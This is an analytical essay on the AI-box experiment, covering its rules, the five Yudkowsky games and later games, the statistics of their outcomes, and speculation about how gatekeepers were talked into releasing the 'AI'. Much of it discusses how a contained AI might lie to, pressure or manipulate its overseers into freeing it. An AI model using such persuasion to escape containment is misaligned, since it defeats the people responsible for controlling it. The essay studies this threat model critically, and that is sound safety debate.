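# The AI-box experiment: objections to it as evidence, and its afterlife in culture

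## The five games, their rules and what the results can show

The AI-box experiment is a two-person game, played over text chat, that Eliezer Yudkowsky devised in 2002 to test an argument about how to handle advanced artificial intelligence safely. One player, the AI party, plays a superintelligent AI whose makers keep it in a box, where it can affect the world only by exchanging text with a person. The other player, the gatekeeper, plays that person and alone decides whether to let the AI out. Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, played the AI party in five games. Three gatekeepers released him and two did not. The players announced the outcomes but kept the conversations secret, and people have argued ever since about what the outcomes show. A 2014 strip of the webcomic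 xkcd introduced the game to many readers who had not encountered the original dispute.

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) presents that dispute as a short dialogue written for SL4, an email list on the future of AI. One speaker proposes to keep a new AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, which thinks faster and better than any person, would talk its keepers into letting it out. The first speaker says he could always refuse, and he cannot imagine anything the AI could say to change that. The second speaker then offers a trial of at least two hours in a private chat channel, with $10 for the gatekeeper if he has not let the AI out by the end. Yudkowsky called this payment the handicap.

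The speaker who trusts the box can think of no argument that would move him, and concludes that none exists. Replying to a sceptic on the list the next day, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that the point of the game was to show that people who reason this way are wrong. He explained the logic more fully in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), where he wrote that when someone cannot think of a convincing argument, it means only that a mental search has not yet found one.

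### The rules

In the first two games, the players agreed only on secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after the second game and put it on his website, where he says he had voluntarily followed the AI party's rules in both games. His only comment there on the gatekeeper's rules is that he wishes he had thought to specify them earlier.

Under the protocol, the gatekeeper must talk to the AI party for at least the agreed minimum time, and may not spend it turned away from the screen listening to music. The AI party can continue for as long as the gatekeeper will listen. Yudkowsky later told the list that the second game lasted about four hours.

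The AI party wins only if the gatekeeper releases it voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count. Neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a molecular factory, although a real AI could use such a factory to escape. In this respect, winning the game is harder than escaping would be for a real AI, which would not need anyone's considered consent.

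The AI party may promise the gatekeeper anything within the story but nothing outside it, which rules out bribes, real threats and any money beyond the handicap. Within the story, the AI party may lie freely and decides the results of the gatekeeper's tests. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI party can say it has been delivered, and if he inspects the AI's source code, the AI party decides what he finds. The gatekeeper is free to disregard all of this. He may argue logically or illogically, or simply refuse to let the AI out. He may also drop out of character and remind himself that he is talking to a man over the internet, as long as he continues the conversation.

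The gatekeeper has the final say in disputes over the rules and must announce a release himself. Yudkowsky considered this a safeguard against cheating because an AI party could break the rules only with the gatekeeper's consent, and getting that consent would itself be informative. After the game the players publish only the outcome, mainly so that onlookers cannot claim they would have resisted whatever argument worked.

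A win is surprising mainly because the gatekeeper may refuse without giving reasons. A gatekeeper who types "no" every few minutes for two hours cannot lose. But Yudkowsky wrote this permission down only after two gatekeepers had let him out. The agreed terms of those games left open whether a gatekeeper could ignore the fiction, and a player who felt he owed the AI party a fair hearing inside the story would have been easier to persuade. The later games are somewhat better evidence. Russell Wallace, one of the gatekeepers who held out, wrote that he and Yudkowsky had followed the letter and the spirit of the protocol.

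Yudkowsky never meant the contest to be balanced. When Anders Sandberg, another member of the list, suggested trying the scenario with his gaming group, Yudkowsky asked him to label any results as role-playing. He explained that a role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance, whereas the AI party having no chance at all would have been a valid result of the experiment.

### The record

| Game | Gatekeeper | Date | Outcome |
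|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nathan Russell | March 2002 | AI party won |
| 2 | David McFadzean | July 2002 | AI party won |
| 3 | Carl Shulman | between July 2002 and October 2008 | AI party won |
| 4 | Russell Wallace | between July 2002 and October 2008 | Gatekeeper won |
| 5 | D. Alex | between July 2002 and October 2008 | Gatekeeper won |

The wiki article *AI-box experiment* dates Russell's message about his result to 8 March 2002 and McFadzean's to 5 July. The dates of the other three games are less certain. Yudkowsky described them in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, which readers were linking to by 9 October 2008, but he gave no dates or names there. He said that people had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out, and that he won the first of these games, lost the next two and then stopped. A web history, also called *AI-Box Experiment*, dates the three games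 to 2004 and 2005 but gives no source, so it is safer to say only that they took place between July 2002 and October 2008.

Yudkowsky's own page of rules still lists only the first two games, both of which he won. This misled at least one reader, who commented under the 2008 essay to offer Yudkowsky a new game at 20 to 1 and said he had known only of the successes until then. The omission looks more like neglect than concealment, since Yudkowsky himself disclosed the losses and said he had never got around to adding the later games.

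### Three claims

On that page Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves readers to decide, according to their philosophy of science, whether an anecdote is better than nothing. The answer depends largely on what the anecdote is meant to support. Someone might cite the games to show that a human can talk a resolute person into releasing the AI, that this happens often, or that a superintelligence would succeed.

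One sound case is enough to show that a gatekeeper can be persuaded to release the AI, however many other games the AI player loses. McFadzean's game comes closest to being such a case. According to Yudkowsky, McFadzean knew that the previous gatekeeper had given in but did not regard that as proof. After some serious thought, he said he could not imagine anything that even a transhuman AI could say to get him to release it. He then released it, giving up $20. If he meant what he said beforehand and acted freely at the end, he was wrong about himself. Some onlookers had also expected a different outcome. One reader of LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, later recalled predicting with high confidence, before any game had taken place, that nobody would let Yudkowsky out.

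In *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the list, admired the results but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been. He pointed out that they had only said they were firm, and asked what consequences they imagined would follow if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He proposed that other people question each gatekeeper in public before the game and offer the gatekeeper reasons to refuse, so that readers could see how strong the resolve was at the start. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to his page. Three wins give the possibility claim three chances at a sound case, but the chances are not independent, because the same doubt about what was said in an unpublished conversation applies to each.

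### What five games say about a rate

Estimating how often a gatekeeper gives way means counting losses as well as wins, and five games are very few. Three wins in five is a success rate of 60%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to about 95%, and the record is compatible with any true rate in that range. If the true rate were near 15%, an AI party would win three or more games out of five only about one time in forty; if it were near 95%, winning three or fewer would be about equally rare. After the first two games, the interval already ran from about 16% to 100%. The later three barely changed the lower end but lowered the upper end, making it very unlikely that Yudkowsky could beat practically anyone. At a success rate of 99%, he would lose two or more games in only about one set of five in a thousand.

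Even this range overstates how much the data can show. The calculation treats the five games as independent and equally likely to succeed, which they hardly were. Yudkowsky played the AI every time and may have learned from one game to the next. The amount of money at stake also changed. The gatekeepers had come to him, as LessWrong's *AI boxing containment* notes, so any success rate describes one persuader against a few volunteers.

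Small samples can still be informative about extreme hypotheses, and a LessWrong commenter defended the games on this ground. The commenter thought the games were better evidence than ordinary anecdotes because Yudkowsky had announced the experiment before there were results, but took them to show a reasonable possibility rather than a high probability. Using 1% as a reasonable low figure for how often a gatekeeper would fail, the commenter concluded that the record was statistically significant.

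The arithmetic is right. There are ten ways to arrange three wins among five games, five ways to arrange four and one way to arrange five, so at a 1% rate the probability of three or more wins is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. One might worry that Yudkowsky stopped when he started losing, which makes five a less than innocent number. It changes little here. If he had planned from the start to play until he lost twice in a row, a 1% rate would have given him three or more wins with a probability of about 1 in 127,000. Milder hypotheses fare better. At a rate of 10% the probability of three or more wins in five is about 1 in 117, and at 20% it is about 1 in 17, which is not especially remarkable.

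The calculation justifies rejecting the 1% hypothesis, but the commenter chose that figure for illustration, and people who distrust the games do not usually think Yudkowsky won by luck. They suspect that something other than persuasion within the role-play produced the wins. Perhaps the gatekeeper wanted to help a cause, misunderstood what he was allowed to do, or had agreed the result with Yudkowsky in advance. Each of these explanations also predicts a win rate far above 1%, so the calculation does not favour persuasion over any of them.

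### From a human persuader to a superintelligence

Finney made the third claim, that the wins were a tribute to Yudkowsky's skill and that a superintelligence should be far more able to convince people. The reasoning is that if a man can win by typing for a few hours, a mind that can do everything he can and more should do at least as well in the same position.

Losses matter less to this claim than wins do, because a stronger persuader might succeed where a weaker one failed. But if a win is evidence that a superintelligence would get out, a loss must be some evidence that it would not, as Yudkowsky concedes in his remark about a fair answer. The difference in strength can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human playing the AI would win 30% of games if a superintelligence could reliably talk its way out, and 5% if it could not. A win is then six times as probable if the claim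 is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 6. For a loss the ratio is 70 to 95, or about 0.74, so it would take roughly six losses to cancel one win.

Those numbers apply to a real AI only if the games resemble the real situation in the ways that matter. Some differences would make escape harder for a real AI. The protocol allows a single gatekeeper, who has full authority to open the box and may not consult anyone, whereas a real laboratory could require several people to agree. Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers among the variants that others might try. Other differences would make escape easier, since a real AI could spend months making its case or get out through a Trojan gift, which the rules do not count as a release.

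The inference is weakest where it depends on why the gatekeeper changed his mind. If an argument or pressure persuaded him and would work equally well on someone guarding a real AI, a superintelligence could use it too. But if he gave in because he knew that no AI existed and that letting one out would hurt nobody, a superintelligence would not have that advantage. A win of this kind would be about as probable whether or not the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1, however many such wins there were.

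## Secret transcripts and the guesses about how the games were won

Only the players know why three gatekeepers gave in. Under Yudkowsky's rules, neither player may reveal more than the outcome without the other's consent, and the five conversations have stayed private. Readers have been guessing at their contents since 2002.

### Why the conversations are secret

In July 2002, after the second game, a member of the SL4 list asked to see the conversations. Yudkowsky refused because he expected readers to say only that they would not have been convinced. He wrote that as long as they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them. Someone who trusts the box could read the argument that worked on McFadzean, prepare an answer to it, and still trust himself to resist all the others.

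Yudkowsky added that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password". On many computers the root password gives complete control, so the phrase suggests a form of words that would work on anybody. He may have been joking, and he wrote it before he lost two games. A commenter under his 2008 essay pointed out that a man with that power would have no trouble finding donors for the Singularity Institute. Another replied that he might have the power but think it wrong to use it for money. That is possible, but it does not explain why he lost two games he was trying hard to win.

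The protocol also mentions embarrassment. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI party is free of the usual ethical constraints on persuasion, and secrecy means that neither player has to worry about looking foolish afterwards, whether through the AI party's trickery or the gatekeeper's obstinacy.

In the comments under *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky was more uneasy about the games. He had wanted to play the first one partly because he thought he had an ability he could never test in real life. He stopped partly because going all out against someone meant practising skills he did not think he should practise. He had also come to doubt that the gatekeepers understood what they were agreeing to well enough to give informed consent. He gave this as a reason for stopping, and some readers took it as the reason for the secrecy as well.

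Yudkowsky has given one hint about his method. When users of Hacker News, a technology forum, voted a thread of questions for him onto its front page, he answered that there was no "super-clever special trick" and that he "just did it the hard way". If he meant this literally, no single secret phrase won the games. But "the hard way" could describe either hours of patient pressure or a carefully prepared appeal to the gatekeeper's conscience. He also wrote in the essay that he had not bribed the other player or otherwise violated the spirit of the experiment.

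### The objection to secret data

Ron Garret, a reader of the 2008 essay, responded "I defy the data," with a smiley. He thought Yudkowsky was hiding the conversations because he had used methods he considered unethical, and he found this reason unconvincing. Garret argued that with only the gatekeeper's word that the AI party had won, nobody could rule out that the two players had agreed to say so, and that the history of pseudo-science is full of hoaxes. He first complained that secret protocols have no place in science, then corrected himself because Yudkowsky had published the protocol, and objected to the secret data instead. Anyone can play a new game under the same rules, and some later players have released their transcripts, but outsiders cannot check what happened in the original five games.

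Another commenter compared Yudkowsky to a conjuror. In the commenter's view, someone who wants to pass off tricks as real powers avoids repeating a trick too often before the same audience, and stops after a success if he doubts he can do it again, whereas a scientist publishes the method and repeats the demonstration as often as people need. The commenter suspected that Yudkowsky's method was closer to an unreliable trick and would look much less impressive once explained, but still thought the games showed that keeping an AI in a box is harder than it first appears.

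The comparison with the scientist is fair, but the one with the conjuror fits less well. A conjuror protecting his reputation would have stopped after three wins, but Yudkowsky kept playing, lost twice and told people about it. Repeating the game would also have revealed little about his method, since the audience heard only who won.

Publishing the conversations would not have satisfied everyone. In *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), a LessWrong user called Timwi wrote that nothing about a chat could rationally convince him until he saw it. Another user replied that seeing it should not convince him either, because someone might have handed him a fake log. That is true, but a log would still let readers see whether the gatekeeper gave in too easily, or whether the players had spent the time discussing publicity instead of the AI. Forging several hours of believable conversation is also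 much harder than announcing a result.

Garret himself later found a better argument for secrecy. He volunteered to play the AI in a game and, while preparing, assumed that winning required secrecy. This led him to an approach that would stop working once he described it, because anyone who heard it would reply, correctly, that it would never work on them. He lost the game, so the approach remains unproven. One reader objected that if a real AI could escape by such an argument, every AI researcher ought to hear it and become immune. Another answered that people immune to one argument might overestimate their protection against arguments nobody had thought of yet.

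The disagreement is partly about what the games are for. If laboratories will rely on gatekeepers anyway, publishing a winning argument would help train them. Yudkowsky wanted people to stop relying on gatekeepers, and publishing an argument they could study and dismiss might do more harm than good for that purpose.

### Bribery and collusion

Garret said he would have won by telling the gatekeeper that they both knew the game was fake, that he had just sent $500, and that he would send another $500 if the gatekeeper announced the AI's release. The offer would be tempting because it far exceeds the handicap of $10 or $20. He thought such a bribe was by far the more likely explanation of Yudkowsky's wins.

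The rules forbid the AI party from bribing the gatekeeper, and the protocol gives a promise of $100 after the game as an example. But this wouldn't stop players who were willing to break the rules, and requiring the gatekeeper's consent wouldn't help if he had agreed to the bribe.

One reader replied, more practically, that Yudkowsky had too much to lose. Yudkowsky would have had to make the offer in writing to someone who had come forward to prove him wrong and who could end his career by posting a few lines publicly. Garret answered that this depended on how much risk a person was willing to take. He said he had enormous respect for Yudkowsky, but that simply assuming he was honest would be the kind of bias the blog existed to overcome.

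The gatekeepers were very probably real people, though a real person could still have agreed to help Yudkowsky. His announcement of July 2002 named Nathan Russell and David McFadzean and linked to messages about their games in the list's public archive. In 2008 a reader spent five minutes looking for Nathan Russell and found evidence of him from other sources. When Garret asked how anyone could know that Yudkowsky had not invented Russell Wallace, Wallace pointed out that he had not let the AI out.

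The two losses count against bribery as a regular practice. If Yudkowsky could buy wins, he had little reason to lose twice and say so. Staged losses could have made the wins more believable, but only if people knew about them, and Yudkowsky never added his losses to the page where most readers look for the results. A single sympathetic gatekeeper may still have agreed to help.

Timwi suggested two other ways to win. The AI party might make real threats, for example to hire a killer or spread a false accusation. Or it might declare that it has supplied a text that makes the gatekeeper release it, since the rules let it declare that it has supplied a cure for cancer. The rules plainly forbid such threats, as they do bribes. The second trick fails because the AI party can dictate events in the story but not the choice of the gatekeeper, who can accept that such a text exists and still type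 "no".

### The meta-argument

Many readers preferred a guess that requires no money. Silas Barta, another commenter under the essay, suggested that Yudkowsky only had to convince the gatekeeper that an announced release would do good, because it would draw attention to the problem of making AI safe. This is a meta-argument, an argument about the real-world effects of the game's published result. Robert Miles, who later became known for his videos on AI safety, set it out in more detail:

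1. Someone will probably build an AI that can improve itself, and such an AI would be extremely dangerous.
2. A superhuman AI could always persuade its keeper to release it, using means that no human player has, such as proof of a coming disaster that only the AI can prevent.
3. If the gatekeeper in this well-known game keeps the AI in, more people will believe that boxes work, and some of them may rely on one.
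4. The possible harm is vastly greater than the loss of $10, so the gatekeeper should say that the AI party persuaded him and never tell anyone how.

Miles expected this to work on him. It would explain why someone might give up money and appear gullible, and why he would keep quiet afterwards, since the fourth step requires silence. The gatekeepers' silence is therefore no evidence against the guess. Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI safety researcher, had assumed when he first heard of the game that Yudkowsky won this way. Learning more about the rules made him think it less likely, but learning that Yudkowsky had lost some games made him think it more likely, because he expected the technique to work only some of the time.

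The rules don't clearly permit or forbid the argument. They bar the AI party from offering "real-world considerations" to persuade the gatekeeper. Some commenters thought this plainly covered an appeal to public opinion, and that leaving the story broke the spirit of the game anyway. Others replied that the AI party would only be pointing out an existing consequence, not offering anything. The wording allows both readings, because a consideration can be a reason or, as in contract law, something of value given in exchange. The narrower, contractual reading fits the protocol's examples better, since they concern payments and hired thugs, and the same rule also excludes "real-world material stakes" other than the handicap. The gatekeeper also has the final say over the rules, and the AI party may try to persuade him how to interpret them, so a gatekeeper who found the meta-argument convincing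 could have allowed it.

The first two games came before the written rules, so they have to be judged by how Yudkowsky understood the ban he says he followed. Barta later wrote that he still considered the argument legitimate "despite even EY's claims", which suggests that Yudkowsky did not. Miles doubted that Yudkowsky had used it, because he did not believe Yudkowsky would break the spirit of a self-imposed rule.

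The argument also works only on a receptive gatekeeper. The game was meant for people who believed in boxes and wanted to show that they worked, and who would have no reason to grant the second step. But Yudkowsky wrote that the people who offered him thousands of dollars for the later games seemed curious rather than sincerely convinced that an AI could not persuade them. Some of them might therefore have accepted the second step from the start.

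One commenter argued that if Yudkowsky did win this way, he had still convinced his opponent that gatekeepers are fallible, which was the point of the experiment. Another compared this to faking the cloning of Sasquatch and calling it honest because the aim was to prove that Sasquatch could be cloned. Whether such a win would be honest depends on what the gatekeeper did. If he entered the game determined to refuse and then chose to release the AI, Yudkowsky talked him out of a firm resolution, and the game is evidence that this is possible. If he only agreed to say that he had released it, the announcement was false. The two cases are hard to distinguish because releasing the AI in the game means only saying so. In either case, we would learn very little about a real AI, since nobody guarding one would release it to warn the public about the danger of releasing it.

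### "No cheap tricks"

In reply to Barta's suggestion, Wallace wrote that he could not discuss specifics but that there had been "no cheap tricks". When another reader asked how close he had come to giving in, he said he had treated the AI's release as a serious question throughout but had never been on the verge of agreeing to it. Wallace had beaten Yudkowsky and had no obvious reason to protect him. If Yudkowsky had routinely offered bribes, he would probably have offered Wallace one.

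However, Wallace kept the AI in, so his testimony covers a game that Yudkowsky lost, and Yudkowsky may have played differently in the games he won. The same assurance from Russell or McFadzean, who let the AI out, would be stronger evidence. Barta also pointed out that nobody had said what made a trick cheap. Another reader thought that Yudkowsky might have told the gatekeeper that the game had serious consequences and deserved better than a repeated "no", and that this need not count as a cheap trick. Wallace's testimony therefore does not clearly rule out an appeal to real-world effects, even in his game.

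The AI party may also have won by persuasion inside the story. Yudkowsky dismissed the simplest guesses, such as a threat to destroy the world or an offer of a trillion dollars, because the gatekeeper would just keep saying no. Other readers proposed acausal trade, a supposed bargain between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other's choices. One commenter thought it was a mistake to look for an argument that would convince a calm person reading a blog. Over two hours or more, the AI party could find what upset or moved this particular gatekeeper and wear down his composure, until he needed only a reason good enough to save face. This would fit the hint about the hard way, the concern about embarrassment and Yudkowsky's unease about consent. It is still a guess, but it requires less dishonesty from the people involved than the other guesses do.

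### What a reported win is worth

How much a reported win should change someone's mind depends on how often the other explanations would produce the same report. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a reader starts out 5% confident that a human can win by argument inside the game, and thinks that if this is true, a game like Yudkowsky's would produce a reported win half the time.

If the claim is false, a reported win must have some other cause, such as collusion or a meta-argument. Suppose first that these causes would produce a reported win in only 1% of games. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. The reader began as a firm sceptic, with odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 50 gives 250 to 95, so the reader should now think the claim probably true, with a probability of about 72%.

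If other causes would produce a reported win 25% of the time, the ratio is only 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. The odds become 10 to 95, and the probability rises from 5% to about 10%. Two people who differ only in how far they trust an unpublished game can therefore reach very different conclusions from the same announcement.

Multiplying the ratio of 50 once for each of the three wins would give 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 and bring the reader close to certainty, but only on the assumption that any other cause of a win would have to arise independently each time. Yudkowsky played the AI in all three games, and if he had a meta-argument that worked on sympathetic gatekeepers, he could have used it every time.

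Suppose that, if the claim is false, Yudkowsky could win only with a hidden method of this kind, which he had a 2% chance of having and which worked half the time. The probability of a first win is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, as before. The probability of three wins in three games is 0.02 × 0.5³ = 0.25%, compared with 0.5³ = 12.5% if the claim is true. The ratio is still 50, so the reader's belief stays at about 72%. The second and third wins add no evidence because they are just as likely with the hidden method as with honest persuasion. Wins by an unconnected AI party would add more, since that person would be less likely to have the same method.

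Better safeguards could make other causes of a win less likely without revealing the winning argument. Hal Finney proposed questioning the gatekeeper in public before the game. This would help expose a gatekeeper who was not really committed, but it would do little to prevent a bribe. Yudkowsky promised to suggest the questioning the next time he played, but his account of the three later games doesn't mention any.

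A LessWrong commenter has since suggested that, with both players' permission, a trusted third party could read the log and answer a few questions, such as whether the AI party offered real money or the gatekeeper gave in to promote AI safety. Onlookers would learn whether the players had kept to the role-play, but the argument itself would stay secret, since Yudkowsky's main concern was that people would pick it apart. The third party could miss a bribe arranged outside the chat.

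## Who played, for what stakes, and what later games and studies add

Even if a log showed that both players had kept to the rules, the result would be evidence only about the people who played. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers came from a small circle of people interested in AI risk, and he decided which challenges to accept. One LessWrong reader with no ties to the Singularity Institute thought that persuading an outsider would count for more than persuading Carl Shulman, but assumed that outsiders did not qualify. Someone else replied that the main qualification had been having enough money to get Yudkowsky to play, and called this a clever way to raise funds.

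The usual reply is that the early gatekeepers were sceptics. Yudkowsky said he would play only people who seriously proposed to box a superhuman AI and said they could not imagine how it would persuade them. Choosing such people should make the game harder for the AI party. This reply works poorly for the last three gatekeepers, though it works for McFadzean, because those three had money to offer and Yudkowsky thought them merely curious. Still, if pliable volunteers explained his wins, he should have done better against these three than against the sceptics, but he won only one of the three games.

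Yudkowsky was answering sceptics who planned to keep an AI boxed until it convinced them that it was friendly, so they already accepted that something it said or did could justify opening the box. A gatekeeper who becomes convinced and opens the box has followed that plan, and what matters is whether he judged the AI correctly. The game cannot test his judgement, because there is no real AI whose friendliness he could judge.

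Selection also matters less if the same kind of people would guard a real AI. A laboratory would probably choose its gatekeepers from people who work on AI and have read about its risks, which describes Yudkowsky's opponents fairly well. But the laboratory could test the candidates first and reject anyone who gave in.

### Guarding an AI that does not exist

Every gatekeeper knows that nothing terrible will happen if they give in. Datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, described releasing a housemate called Ra. One reader could not see what this had to do with AI safety, since Datawitch had known all along that no malign superintelligence would get loose.

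Datawitch answered that the game also removes most of what would make a real AI hard to resist. The gatekeeper has to hold out for two hours, not indefinitely as a full-time job. The AI party is not a superintelligence and cannot copy itself to another computer while the gatekeeper hesitates. Datawitch concluded only that a human win under these handicaps is weak evidence that a superintelligence could win too, not that the handicaps exactly offset the lack of danger. That conclusion is reasonable, but nobody knows how to weigh the handicaps against the lack of danger.

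Prison guards face a similar test, but with real danger. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* doubts that Yudkowsky, if imprisoned, could talk a guard into releasing him within a few hours. Guards rarely free anyone voluntarily, even prisoners more intelligent than they are, and the essay treats this as a reason to suspect the reported wins. Users of a forum for the role-playing game Eclipse Phase had discussed the same comparison in *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread started by Byzantine Laser. One of them attributed the difference between guards and gatekeepers to the system around the guard, which checks his decisions and can punish him for disloyalty. If that is right, prisons are evidence that institutions resist persuasion well, but weaker evidence about a lone gatekeeper like Yudkowsky's, who answers to nobody.

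A related complaint is that the rules let the AI party dictate test results, whereas a real AI would have to pass the tests. This rule is defensible as a stand-in for abilities that a superintelligence might really have. It is harder to defend when the AI party announces that the AI's source code looks safe, because accepting this means assuming that no inspection could reveal a danger, which is part of what people disagree about.

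The gatekeeper may ignore such announcements, but some gatekeepers evidently find this difficult. Tuxedage, a LessWrong user who played several games in 2013, once let the gatekeeper, Alexei, decide the facts of the story instead. Alexei had worried that he might feel compelled to release an AI whose makers had taken every possible precaution. He kept the AI in, but said he had come close to losing a couple of times and was convinced that he would have lost under the original rule.

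A player can also become absorbed in a game while knowing it is fictional. Russell Wallace, who kept Yudkowsky in the box, said he had been too immersed to think about the money. His remark makes the lack of real danger seem a little less important, and it counts somewhat against the theory that money decided the later games.

### Did money decide the games?

That theory comes from Shulman, the only gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky when large outside stakes, meaning real money on the result beyond the handicap, were involved. He thought the stakes in the last three games were more than a hundred times those in the first two. He had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods, and he suspected that Wallace and D. Alex had cared about it more. In his view, Yudkowsky did well when the stakes were low or the player was indifferent to them, but could not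 beat anyone with a meaningful motive outside the game, whether money or status.

Five games are too few to confirm that the stakes affected the results. Going by the size of the stakes alone, Yudkowsky won both low-stakes games and one of the three high-stakes games. There are ten ways to pick two games out of five, and three of them pick two wins, so a split at least this favourable to low stakes would arise by chance 30% of the time. If Shulman counts as a low-stakes player because he was indifferent to the stakes, Yudkowsky won all three low-stakes games and lost both high-stakes ones, and the figure falls to 10%. But Shulman proposed this grouping after the results were known, and it depends on his own account of his state of mind. No grouping of three wins and two losses can give a figure below 10%, which is too high to rule out chance.

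Other things changed along with the money. The last three gatekeepers played after Yudkowsky had written down the rules and after two people had publicly given in, so they had more reason to prepare. Yudkowsky also made sure they could afford to lose, which would have weakened the effect of the stakes. If Wallace remembered correctly, money does not explain one of the two losses.

Money is also an imperfect substitute for danger. A bet gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even if he decides that releasing the AI would be right within the story. A real gatekeeper's fear depends on what he believes about the AI, so the AI could remove that fear by convincing him it was safe. If Shulman is right about the games, a laboratory might do well to copy the bet by rewarding its gatekeepers for refusing, whatever they come to believe.

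Shulman released the AI in the game, but he still favours boxing where it makes sense.

### Games by other players

Ron Garret played the AI and lost. A longer series by Justin Corwin, a member of the SL4 list, would be more interesting, but the accounts of it are second-hand. One LessWrong reader recalled games in which everyone released the AI except a fundamentalist Christian, who thought the whole field of AI immoral and would not discuss the matter beyond a certain point. Another reader traced this memory to an SL4 message, apparently Corwin's. The first reader believed that the gatekeepers came from outside the LessWrong community, which would make the series a strong answer to the selection objection. But that reader also called the memory "extremely fallible" and gave no number of games, so the account is no basis for an estimate.

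Later players left better records.

| AI party | Gatekeeper | Date | Outcome | Evidence beyond the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuxedage | LessWrong user | January 2013 | Gatekeeper won | Comments by both players |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | September 2013 | AI party won | A reader checked the log |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | September 2013 | Gatekeeper won | Testimony from both players |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | September 2013 | Gatekeeper won | Testimony from both players; Alexei checked the log |
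| Tuxedage | Anonymous | Late 2013 | AI party won | None |
| pinkgothic | Tarwedge | 2015 | AI party won | Published log, partly rebuilt from memory |
| Ra | Datawitch | 2024 | AI party won | Gatekeeper's account |

Tuxedage gives his record as three wins and three losses. This seems to include a game he won as the gatekeeper, which would leave him with two wins and three losses as the AI.

Tuxedage's rules favored the AI party more than Yudkowsky's did. Yudkowsky's rules let the gatekeeper type "k" after every message without considering it, or browse other websites during the game, as Tuxedage explained in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Tuxedage banned both. A win under his rules is therefore weaker evidence about a gatekeeper who has decided not to listen.

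SoundLogic, who released him under these rules, later stopped standing by the decision and described it as a phase that had lasted quite a while. Under Yudkowsky's protocol, if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI party can declare that the week has passed. A laboratory could insist on a real week, and with a gatekeeper like SoundLogic that might be enough to keep the AI in.

Tuxedage chose the highest bidders as opponents for the two games he lost in September 2013. Each paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 if he had won. The winnings would have gone to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a cause the players may well have supported.

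Before playing Tuxedage, Alexei put his chance of losing at 2%, and the anonymous gatekeeper put his below 1%. Tuxedage put his own chances of winning at 90% and 85%, though he gave the first figure before agreeing to change the rules for Alexei. His estimates implied only a 1.5% chance of losing both games, but he lost both. Afterward, Alexei thought Tuxedage would have an 80% chance of beating an average person, and the anonymous gatekeeper said 90%. Both also said the game was much harder than they had expected, and their testimony deserves some weight because they had no loss to excuse. It is weaker evidence of how often Tuxedage would beat an average person, since neither had seen him play one.

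The gatekeepers in these games also were not people who thought they could resist a superintelligence. Alexei had already put a boxed superhuman AI's chance of beating him at 99%, and the anonymous gatekeeper had put it at 50%. Tuxedage acknowledged that this differed from Yudkowsky's games and was not sure he had changed anyone's mind about boxing.

### A published win

The most fully documented win is pinkgothic's, described in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015), which was published with the gatekeeper's consent. The players knew each other from years of online role-playing and used Tuxedage's rules. Tarwedge, the gatekeeper, intended to keep the AI in by any means and thought pinkgothic had no chance of winning. He put a real boxed AI's chance of persuading him at 25% before the game and 90% after it.

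Tarwedge's computer restarted during the game, and the players rebuilt the missing part of the log from memory soon afterwards. A colleague of pinkgothic's reviewed the game and counted it as a win. The players had agreed beforehand that competent people had built the AI, and the colleague was concerned that this might have made the gatekeeper more trusting, though probably not enough to change the result.

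The release also came two minutes late, after two hours and 32 minutes. The players had agreed that the AI would lose if it was still in the box after two and a half hours. Tarwedge said he had not thought to check the clock. The overrun hardly makes the release less voluntary, but a gatekeeper playing strictly to win would have noticed that he had already won.

Publication had much the effect that Yudkowsky had predicted. One reader said he would never do what Tarwedge did if he were worried that the AI was unfriendly. He still found the log very convincing evidence that somebody would let a real AI out, so publishing a win can evidently persuade people that others are vulnerable even when they don't think they are vulnerable themselves. Another reader accepted that the result seemed real but still did not believe it.

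Datawitch's loss in 2024 is harder to assess. The players lived together, staked no money and did not announce the game publicly beforehand, although Datawitch told a few friends. They talked for about four hours, and Datawitch kept the conversation private because it contained personal things. Datawitch had been certain of beating a human but already believed that a superintelligence would get out.

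### Which games people hear about

Any success rate estimated from these reports has to allow for unreported games. Gatekeepers who keep the AI in may see no reason to write about it, since most people expect that result. Commenting on Datawitch's account, one reader mentioned having won "predictably" as the gatekeeper and wondered whether such games went unreported. Another described an easy win against a friend in about 2015. If the AI party won 10 of every 100 games, and players reported all 10 of those wins but only 10 of the gatekeeper's 90, the public record would show ten wins for each side.

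Published logs bias the evidence in the opposite direction. LessWrong readers have noticed that players are more willing to release a log when the gatekeeper wins. A winning gatekeeper can boast about the win, and his method of refusing repeatedly is no secret. A winning AI party may want to keep its approach secret so it can use it again. People who study only the logs will therefore see mostly failed attempts and may conclude that the AI party never has a good argument.

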